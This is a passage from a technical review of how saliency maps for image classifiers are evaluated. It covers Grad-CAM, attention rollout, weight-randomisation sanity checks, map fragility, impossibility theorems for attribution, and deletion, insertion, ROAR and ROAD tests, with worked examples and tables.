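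In Grad-CAM, the weight α is the average effect of a pattern on the class score. Suppose feathers have a weight of 2 and leaves a weight of −1. A position with a feather value of 3 and a leaf value of 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, while a position with only leaves scores below zero, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The resulting map shows where the network found patterns that raise the score. It is as coarse as the feature map, and it has the same weakness as late masking, because a bright spot on the mallard marks the position of features that may have been computed using pixels from the lake.

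A vision transformer's attention weights are available without further calculation. Poolpol and colleagues tested two maps made from them in their breast MRI study. Last-layer attention shows how much the class token takes in from each patch in the final layer. Suppose it takes 80% from a patch on the mallard, and that patch took 90% of its content from the lake one layer earlier. The map then highlights the mallard, although 72% of the mixture comes from the lake. Attention rollout follows such chains by combining the attention weights of all layers. Neither map depends on the class, so "waterbird" and "landbird" get the same map. A large weight also doesn't show that a patch's content affected the score. *FocusViT*, which presented a method in 2026, criticizes rollout for equating attention with importance. Several newer methods, including Gradient Attention Rollout, therefore weight the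 attention by class gradients.

### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting near the output and working back toward the input image. After each step, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

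The paper also trained smaller networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training pictures, reaching over 95% accuracy on them, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the real labels, it cannot explain the relation between pictures and labels. The paper compares this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and getting the same explanations as before.

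The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Those from guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

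Even a network with a single convolutional layer and random filter weights can produce a saliency map that shows edges. The network sets negative filter outputs to zero, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the 3-by-3 outputs around it are positive. Across a uniform patch of sky, this pattern is the same everywhere and the gradient is constant. At the outline of a bird, the pattern changes, so the gradient changes too and the outline appears in the map.

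Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several of the network's blocks had been given random weights, the map still showed a recognisable outline of the bird in the test photograph, a junco, but the signs of its pixel values were scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from before and after randomisation using rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs, but stayed well above zero when they used absolute values.

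### What counts as a changed map?

Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that integrated gradients passes the sanity check if one compares signed values rather than absolute ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) attributes the apparent failure to multiplying the gradients by the input image. On a handwritten digit with a background of zeros, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape remains visible in the map even though the gradients have changed completely.

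Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made a broader objection. A common measure of similarity between maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so this factor is close to zero as well, and the method that produced the noise gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy. Part of their good performance in the test may come from that noise.

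Binder and colleagues also question whether a faithful map should change much when only the top layers are randomised. The lower layers still pick out and filter out the same features, and large values in a feature map tend to dominate the next layer even if its weights are random. They prove that, for a single neuron, if one group of inputs has values ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of inputs, the smaller inputs have only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the larger ones. In a ResNet-34, where shortcuts carry features past each layer, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map that changed completely would overstate how much the network had changed.

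Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test used by Adebayo and colleagues can show whether randomisation affects a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. When they published the paper in 2023, they softened their description of the test from "often overestimated" to "can be overinterpreted". The original results already gave reason for caution about rankings. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and the two methods that failed had the highest SSIM values, yet Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing.

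Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before the comparison, and randomises the network from the bottom upwards. Averaging reduced the noise that had helped gradient methods, and they did worse. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. On these figures, noise explains only a small part of the differences found in 2018.

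The other version drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures whether the map has become more disordered:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here e is the original map, ê is the map of the random network, and ξ is the entropy of the distribution of a map's values, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they spread over many. A positive q means the random network produced the more disordered map. This measure removes the bias of SSIM, but it adds the assumption that a map should become more disordered when the network is randomized.

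### The randomisation test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test, in many versions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that randomise all weights at once, single layers, or successive layers from either end. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly selected layers. These differences make results hard to compare across papers, but the broad pattern found in 2018 has held up for Grad-CAM.

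*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a classifier of apple diseases, using 40 pictures. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 when only the final classifier was random, and to 0.18 when the whole network was. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, had passed the test in 2018. Here its correlation was 0.75 and then 0.81 as the top layers were randomized, and fell to about 0.3 only after earlier layers were randomized too. The paper counts this as a partial failure and warns that it makes SmoothGrad's good scores for locating the diseased spots less convincing. If Binder and colleagues' argument is right, some of this stability is expected while the lower layers remain intact.

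The optimised masks of Trędowicz and colleagues clearly pass the test of whether a saliency map changes when a random network replaces the trained one. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the masks for a trained network and a fully random one had an overlap of 0.042, compared with about 0.6 between repeated searches on one network.

Results vary more for vision transformers. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports, with examples, that its maps break down as the attention layers of a DeiT-small lose their trained weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured many methods on the transformer ViT-B/16. The method whose maps kept the most structure was a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each neuron in proportion to the inputs' contributions.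 Its rank correlation with the original map was still 0.454 when all weights were random.

The same paper also compared the complete routes by which the score travels back through the network, and found that these had changed about as much as they would between two random networks. The pixel map adds up all routes that end at the same pixel, so very different calculations can give similar maps. Across pictures, the similarity of the maps poorly predicted the similarity of the calculations, with correlations no stronger than 0.19.

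*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also applies the test to HiT, a transformer with a built-in contribution map for its patches, and finds that the map changes strongly when the weights do. This shows that the map depends on the weights, but it is not enough to support the paper's inference that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

Cosine similarity can make a saliency map appear to fail a randomisation test even when its ranking of patches has changed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the model's built-in maps before and after full randomisation, where 1 means identical up to scale. But the most highlighted tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have high cosine similarity. For example, three patches with the values 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 have a cosine of 0.95 with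 the same values in reverse order, though the most important patch has become the least important. Integrated gradients on the qZACH-ViT model had a cosine of 0.628.

Most users now treat the test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check while acknowledging Binder and colleagues' objections.

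Changing the selector's weights changes a mask inside a model, because those weights compute the mask. But SANM's selector is a separate network, so randomising only the predictor would leave every mask unchanged. Randomising only AIM's final classifier would likewise leave its masks unchanged. The labels would then be arbitrary, but the mask would still be on the mallard. A mask of this kind reflects what the selector has learned to keep, but doesn't show what the predictor has learned to do with it.

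### Small changes that move the map

A map may depend on the weights and still be unstable. Suppose a classifier follows the "either" rule, so its waterbird score is the larger of the evidence for a bird and the evidence for water. In one photograph these are 1.00 and 0.99, so the gradient is 1 for the bird and 0 for the water. If a faint change to the picture makes them 0.99 and 1.00, the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is now 0 for the bird and 1 for the water. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero switch in the same way. Many current networks consist of a great number of such switches, and an attacker who knows the weights can look for a change that flips the ones that affect the map. Adebayo and colleagues cite two papers with attacks on saliency maps, and Poolpol and colleagues cite later ones that use changes too small for a person to notice.

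A change to the model can have a similar effect. *Unifying VXAI* describes a test that shifts all inputs by a constant and adjusts the network so that its behaviour stays the same. For a linear score S = w·x + b, adding c to every input and subtracting c times the sum of the weights from b leaves all scores unchanged. The gradient is still w, but gradient times input changes. For a pixel with w = 2, x = 0.1 and c = 0.5, it goes from 0.2 to 1.2. Integrated gradients stay the same if the baseline shifts too, but change if it stays at zero. A different convention for storing pixel values is enough to cause these changes, even without an attacker.

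*Playing the Network Backward* gives recent figures for ViT-B/16. The table shows the largest change in the map under small random noise, measured on 200 pictures, and the share of the heatmap that falls on the labelled object. Routing Game is the paper's own family of methods, and its standard setting is the form of relevance propagation described above. KernelSHAP estimates a region's effect by hiding and showing it in many combinations with other regions.

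| Method | Largest change under noise | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.290 | 0.411 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.897 | 0.565 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.597 | 0.517 |
| AttnLRP, made for transformers | 0.456 | 0.644 |
| Routing Game, standard setting | 0.166 | 0.509 |
| Routing Game, tuned to find the object | 0.729 | 0.711 |

The most stable map in this comparison also kept the most structure when the weights were random. This would be expected if the map mostly follows the outlines in the picture, since such a map changes little when either the pixels or the network are disturbed. An edge detector would also do well on stability. Stability is therefore evidence for a method only if the method also passes the randomisation test comfortably.

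Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, report that slight changes to a picture can also easily move a transformer's attention map. They propose that in a "faithful" vision transformer, the patches with the highest attention and the predicted probabilities should both stay mostly the same under small changes to the picture. Their method, denoised diffusion smoothing, adds random noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They prove that this makes an ordinary vision transformer meet both requirements, and that normally distributed noise is close to the best choice. In their experiments, the smoothed transformers withstood attacks better.

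In *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"*, Changlani, Hucko and colleagues (2025) had some difficulty repeating the original work but found that its main claims hold. They also tried other diffusion models for the denoising step.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than it does for Jacovi and Goldberg. A transformer that always attended to the centre of the picture would meet the first requirement perfectly. Smoothing also changes the classifier, so the more stable map describes the smoothed model and does not improve the explanation of the original.

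A map can jump without being wrong. In the example with 1.00 and 0.99, the gradient correctly shows which piece of evidence a tiny change would act on, and that piece really does switch. It does not show everything the classifier relies on. However, the explanation is of little use to a person deciding whether to trust the label if invisible noise can move the highlight from the mallard to the lake.

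It is an open question whether built-in masks are fragile. A hard mask has a threshold at every position, and a small change to the picture can push a position across it. Under the "either" rule, the mask could move from bird to water without the label changing. With early masking, the masks before and after the change would still show exactly which pixels the predictor received, so changing the mask would also change the computation. This isn't true of a heatmap. A simple test of AIM or SANM would be to add slight noise to pictures, discard those whose label changes, and measure how much the masks from before and after the noise overlap in the rest.

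### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that every attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the score. A method is linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each. This large family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the others, so switching from one to the other does not avoid the limit.

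An example with a single feature shows why. Let x be the share of a picture that is lake, with x = 0.5 in the photograph and x = 0 in the baseline. Model A's waterbird score is x. Model B's score is 3x up to x = 0.25 and 1 − x after that. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the photograph, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the lake an attribution of 0.5 in both. But a little more lake would raise model A's score and lower model B's.

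Suppose an analyst uses a rule, possibly a random one, that answers "more lake raises the score" with probability p when the attribution is 0.5. The analyst is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for every possible rule, just as they do for someone who ignores the attribution and guesses. Linearity extends the argument to pictures with many features, because when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, any of them can have such a bend without the attribution revealing it.

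The theorems require two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave like model B near the photograph, a condition neural networks easily meet. The baseline must also extend beyond the small neighbourhood around the photograph, since otherwise its score would constrain the model's behaviour there.

The failure occurs even with simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues find that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for curves of the form axⁿ − x. One example is x² − x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average score, −1/6, as the baseline. At x = 0.7 the score is −0.21, so subtracting the baseline gives an attribution of about −0.04, even though raising x would raise the score. The sign is wrong for half of all values of x on this curve. In their experiments on image classifiers, complete and linear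 methods also performed near chance.

In fairness to integrated gradients, the method divides up a difference from a baseline and was never claimed to predict the effect of a small change. The theorems also concern what can happen across a class of models, so they don't show that an attribution is uninformative for a particular trained network. They do mean that, without further evidence about the model, a high positive value for the lake can't be read as showing that more lake would increase the model's confidence.

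They do not rule out other methods. Plain gradients, which are not complete, give the correct answer to the question about model A and model B as long as the change is small enough. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, running each model at x = 0.45 and x = 0.55 answers the question.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility for much simpler functions, in which a single group of features works together. The "both" rule gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose its score is 1 if bird and water are both present and 0 otherwise. Hiding either one lowers the score by 1, but hiding both also lowers it by 1, not 2, so no pair of separate numbers for bird and water can add up correctly in all three cases. A single number for the group can account for all three, and the paper's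 positive result is for grouped attributions like this.

A hard mask isn't meant to add up to the score, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems don't apply to it. But it is no better for answering their question. Masks for models A and B would both keep the lake, and neither would show that the models respond to more lake in opposite ways. A mask does have the advantage of treating regions as a group, which the "both" rule requires.

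### Different maps for the same picture

Since the formulas measure different things, they often highlight different regions. *qZACH-ViT* shows a retinal scan with several maps for the same model and prediction. Gradient and occlusion methods concentrate on a narrow region near the bottom, while the built-in map and a version of Grad-CAM spread over much more of the scan. In the breast MRI study of Poolpol and colleagues, the methods mostly agreed on the lesion when a malignant one was present, but the maps varied widely when there was no lesion.

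Testing which map is more faithful may not settle such a disagreement, because the maps can tie. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336 when Poolpol and colleagues removed the highlighted patches step by step, but their maps for scans without a lesion looked noticeably different. Rankings can also depend on the test. In *Playing the Network Backward*, different methods performed best on ViT-B/16 at locating the object, withstanding noise, and finding the pixels whose removal lowered the score fastest.

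Even a single method can give different maps depending on its settings. The Routing Game has a temperature that controls how widely it spreads importance. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 lowered the share of the heatmap on the object from 0.723 to 0.461, because the map covered more of the surroundings. The paper suggests that the broader maps may be more informative to a viewer, since the network did use some of those surroundings. The classifier does not determine the right temperature, just as it did not determine the size penalty in Fong and Vedaldi's search.

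The "either" classifier shows that saliency methods can disagree without anyone making a mistake. With evidence of 1.00 for the bird and 0.99 for the water, and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give the bird 1.00 and the water 0. SHAP averages each region's contribution over the two orders in which the regions can be added. The bird adds 1.00 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, so its share is 0.505, and the water gets 0.495. Both methods are linear and complete, so each set of numbers adds up to 1.00, yet one map highlights only the bird and the other highlights both regions almost equally. Neither map shows that hiding the bird alone would lower the score by just 0.01.

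Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, whose work Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, give a related explanation for why saliency methods disagree. They treat common methods as simple approximations of the network, each fitted to a different set of altered versions of the picture, and show that no single method is best for all such sets. On this view, someone who wants to know what happens when the lake disappears should choose a method that compares pictures with and without the lake. The risk is that people instead choose the map that looks most plausible to them.

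A built-in mask removes some of this freedom, since the model computes one mask and uses it. But the same disagreement can arise within the visible region. For example, AIM's mask may keep seven cells on a mallard and five on the water around it. Finding out which of the twelve mattered requires applying another method to the predictor. If that method is a saliency map, every limit described here applies to it too.

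## What does removing or keeping the highlighted pixels prove?

When two maps of the same image disagree, one way to choose between them is to hide the pixels each map highlights, in turn, and run the classifier again. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into two tests that researchers still use routinely. They wanted a measure that did not rely on people's opinions about which parts of an image a classifier should use.

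### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels in the map's order of importance and records the probability of the class after each step. With a good map, the probability should fall early. The insertion test starts from an empty canvas and adds the pixels in the same order, so with a good map the probability should rise early. The score of each test is the area under its curve. If p₀ is the probability at the start and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities after n equal steps, the area is

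$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

A low area is good for deletion and a high area is good for insertion.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "mallard" with probability 0.90, and a map ranks five regions of equal size in the order head, breast, water, reeds, sky.

| Regions removed or added so far | Probability, deletion | Probability, insertion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.00 |
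| head | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| head, breast | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| head, breast, water | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| head, breast, water, reeds | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| all five | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The deletion area is 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.025), or 0.26, and the insertion area is 0.69. Reversing the ranking, so that the sky is removed first and the head last, would give a deletion area of 0.69, because with the same fill this produces the insertion test's pictures in reverse order.

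Each point on a deletion or insertion curve tests necessity or sufficiency, using the classifier's probability instead of its label. The area under the curve averages these tests over regions of every size, so it can hide individual results. For example, the "either" classifier, which needs only the bird or the water, stays confident when only the bird is removed. A map that ranks the bird first and the water last therefore gets a very poor deletion score, because the curve stays flat until the last step. It still gets a nearly perfect insertion score, because the bird alone restores full confidence.

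*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharply focused maps tend to do better on the deletion test and spread-out maps on the insertion test. It treats deletion as the better test because its early images are close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline image.

### The trouble with holes

A classifier trained only on intact pictures may lose confidence when pixels are removed because the input is off-distribution, whatever evidence those pixels held. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the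 original network failed mainly because the damage was unfamiliar.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out square patches in a picture of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of holes. The network made such errors whether they removed the most prominent patches, the least prominent ones or random ones. Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, blacking out a quarter of the patches was enough to make the network's new labels largely unrelated to what remained visible.

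This can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked patches with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's scores on many partly hidden copies of a picture. They then removed the top patches from the ResNet-50's input pictures. The ResNet-50's own LIME ranking changed the predictions about as fast as a ranking made for a different network, and no faster than a random ranking. After they retrained the network with half the patches missing, its own ranking did best, as it should. So the LIME rankings could contain real information about a network even though the first test did not detect it.

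### Choosing what to put in the hole

Jain and colleagues found much the same bias as with black when they filled holes with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture, or a random colour for every pixel. Blur reduced the bias, but it also removed less information, since a person could still roughly identify many pictures that were blurred all over.

For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas, because the classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because they wanted to fool the classifier as quickly as possible and a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. But a fill that lowers the classifier's score faster does not necessarily remove evidence better, since a fill that disrupts the image more would have the same effect.

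A generative model could also fill the gap, which *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) mentions as a way to keep the picture realistic. But a realistic fill may restore what the experimenter wanted to remove. A generator that fills the space around a mallard will probably add more water, and the test would then compare two images that both contain water.

The choice of fill for deleted pixels can change which explanation appears best. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested semiconductor wafer defect classifiers, using one trained network of each type and 198 wafer maps. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

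| Network and explanation | Fill of zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The combination that ranks first by a wide margin when removed pixels are filled with zeros ranks third when they are filled with blur. The paper argues that zero is the natural choice here because these maps use it for places outside the wafer, and it recommends reporting the fill as part of the test. Photographs have no equivalent value, since even a grey pixel represents a colour in the scene.

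Transformers can avoid the choice. Each patch's token carries its own position, and the layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can leave some out without replacing them. Blocking tokens in the attention step, as iFAM does, has the same effect. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a small vision transformer, its predicted label usually stayed the same or changed to a related one. Retraining the model with half of the tokens missing made little difference, so they conclude that experimenters can test the original model without retraining it.

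Painting patches black in the same transformer caused more bias than dropping them, but still much less than in the ResNet, so part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so patches can't be dropped in SANM's ResNet-18 or in AIM's ConvNeXt and ResNet versions.

### How a search exploits artefacts

Searching for a mask by gradient descent makes these problems worse, because the search can use any change that affects the score. Suppose a class score is the sum of 50,000 pixel contributions, half of them +0.0100 and half −0.0099. The total is 250 − 247.5, or 2.5. A mask that dims only the positive pixels by 2% lowers the score by 5, to −2.5. The dimming is too slight to notice and hides no part of the object. The search can find such a mask easily because the gradient shows which pixels to dim.

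Dabkowski and Gal give an example in which a barely visible mask completely destroyed a confident prediction of "tabby cat". Fong and Vedaldi found constant and noise fills especially prone to this, since both can create sharp contrasts that blur cannot. The usual defences are smooth or coarse masks and small random shifts, but *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) points out that these need tuning by hand and prevent the mask from showing fine detail. In SEAMS, Trędowicz and colleagues use a blend of blur and distorted copies as a fill, which serves a similar purpose.

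Coarse masks do not fully solve the problem. Jain and colleagues optimised masks of 14 by 14 patches for a ResNet-50, with a smoothness penalty. In their deletion test, these masks did no better than random ones. Because the test used the same kind of holes as the search, the result does not show whether the masks were poor or the test could not measure their quality.

### Removing and retraining

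Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining on pictures with pixels removed, so that the altered test pictures resemble the training data. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes a map for every training and test picture and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the map found the informative pixels, the new network should perform badly. They repeated each training run five times, on three datasets.

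Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every fraction tested. These methods also did no better than an edge detector. Two variants did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over such copies.

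One argument for retraining comes from an experiment on an artificial dataset with 16 numbers per case, only four of which carry information about the label. The other twelve were deliberately ranked as the most important. Removing numbers in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone.

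But in this example, retraining changes which numbers the model uses. All 16 numbers contain a shared disturbance about ten times as strong as the signal, and the best linear model uses the twelve "uninformative" numbers to subtract it from the other four. The original model depended on those twelve, while the retrained model learned to cancel the disturbance using only the remaining four. ROAR therefore measures which pixels the task requires, which may differ from the pixels a given model uses.

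Waterbirds-100% would expose this difference. Suppose a classifier relies only on water, and a map correctly highlights the water. After ROAR removes the water from every picture, the retrained network can learn to recognise birds instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that redundant features can delay the drop in accuracy. They suggest testing many removal levels to detect redundancy, but this would not help here because the bird is still there when all the water is gone.

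They also tried the reverse, keeping the top pixels and retraining. This more directly tests the claim that a sparse mask shows a sufficient region, but it did little to distinguish the methods, which all had similar accuracy.

### When the holes reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed regions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks, without pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures. EVAL-X was designed to detect this problem in trained selectors, but here no selector had learned to encode the class in the mask. The highlighted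 pixels probably trace enough of the object to reveal its class.

To separate the two sources of information, let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the picture after removal and filling. I is again the mutual information, here in bits, and a vertical bar means "once this is known". Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the part of the mask's information about the class that a network cannot recover from the filled picture.

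Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, and the map correctly highlights the object. After removal, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits of information about the class, but the position of the hole contains 1 bit. The network can detect a plain grey hole, so the mitigator (the part of the hole's information that the fill hides) is 0, and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The network still classifies perfectly, so the test rates a correct map as worthless. If the fill made the hole undetectable, the mitigator would be 1 and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which is the right result.

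The ROAD method (RemOve And Debias) fills in removed pixels in a way that is hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to make the regularity of the fill harder to detect.

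Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Neighbour fill with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
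| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining barely changes the ranking, so ROAD skips it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. The gain in consistency is impressive, but tests that produce similar rankings may still share a bias. Filling one missing pixel from its neighbours is also much easier than filling the hole left by a whole bird. Averaging the neighbours would turn that hole into a smooth patch, which a network could probably recognise.

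### Blurry maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAR and ROAD do share. They blurred existing maps without consulting the model or the picture. If A is the map, k(A) the blurred version, X the picture and Z everything about the model and the explanation method, a standard theorem of information theory gives

$$I(Z;k(A)\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X).$$

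Blurring a map improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, although many of the differences were small. Blurring cannot add information about the model, so it should not make a map look more faithful.

The shape of the removed regions seems to be the cause. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of 200 bird species, retraining a ResNet-50 each time. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

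| Share of the picture removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 76 | 73 | 71 | 68 | 62 |
| One random rectangle | 66 | 44 | 28 | 17 | 5 |

A network can reconstruct a lone missing pixel from those around it, so removing a random rectangle destroys far more of the picture than removing scattered pixels, even though the rectangle contains no information about the model. This casts some doubt on the ranking by Hooker and colleagues, whose random control removed scattered pixels. They noticed that the two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of the advantage may come from the compact shape of the removed areas. Masks made of large cells, like AIM's, or trained to be smooth, like SANM's, would benefit in the same way. A fairer control would move the same shape to a random place in the picture.

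### Practice in 2025 and 2026

These warnings have only partly changed practice. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which explains the answers of a model that takes both pictures and text, uses a blank canvas for insertion and treats better deletion and insertion scores as evidence that the highlighted regions have a stronger causal effect. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) fills in missing pixels from a heavily blurred copy to keep the pictures closer to natural ones. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, warns that deletion results depend on the deletion scheme. Its task has only two classes, so there is no third label to stand for missing evidence, and it therefore adapts the removal to the class. It tests this on only 44 images.

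Poolpol and colleagues examined the tests themselves in a breast MRI study. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. A vision transformer processed each scan slice by slice, and a second transformer combined the slices. The model's accuracy was 57%. For each scan, they made maps with seven methods, removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the model's confidence.

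They compared four ways of removing a patch. "Black" set it to ten standard deviations below the mean and "white" to ten above, both outside the range of any test scan. The third filled the patch with the scan's own lowest value. The fourth, attention masking, blocked the patch inside the transformer, so it needed no fill. The table shows deletion areas for a random order and four of the attribution methods. Grad-SAM weights attention maps by class gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over positions.

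| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, removing random parts of the scan lowers confidence almost as fast as removing the parts that the best map highlights, so the patches themselves must cause most of the drop. With attention masking, random removal lowers confidence much less, and the gap between it and the best methods grows from 0.009 to 0.176. The two best methods are also clearly ahead of random removal when the fill is white or the lowest value. Poolpol and colleagues write that all the fixed-value fills leave the methods close to random, but their numbers support this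 only for black.

The study also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. For the two leading methods, this conclusion rests on differences of only 0.001 to 0.010, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every comparison. The study shows that a bad fill can hide the difference between a good map and a random one, but it doesn't show which of the two leading methods is better. The deletion area for GMAR, another attention-based method, also needs checking, because with attention masking it is 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

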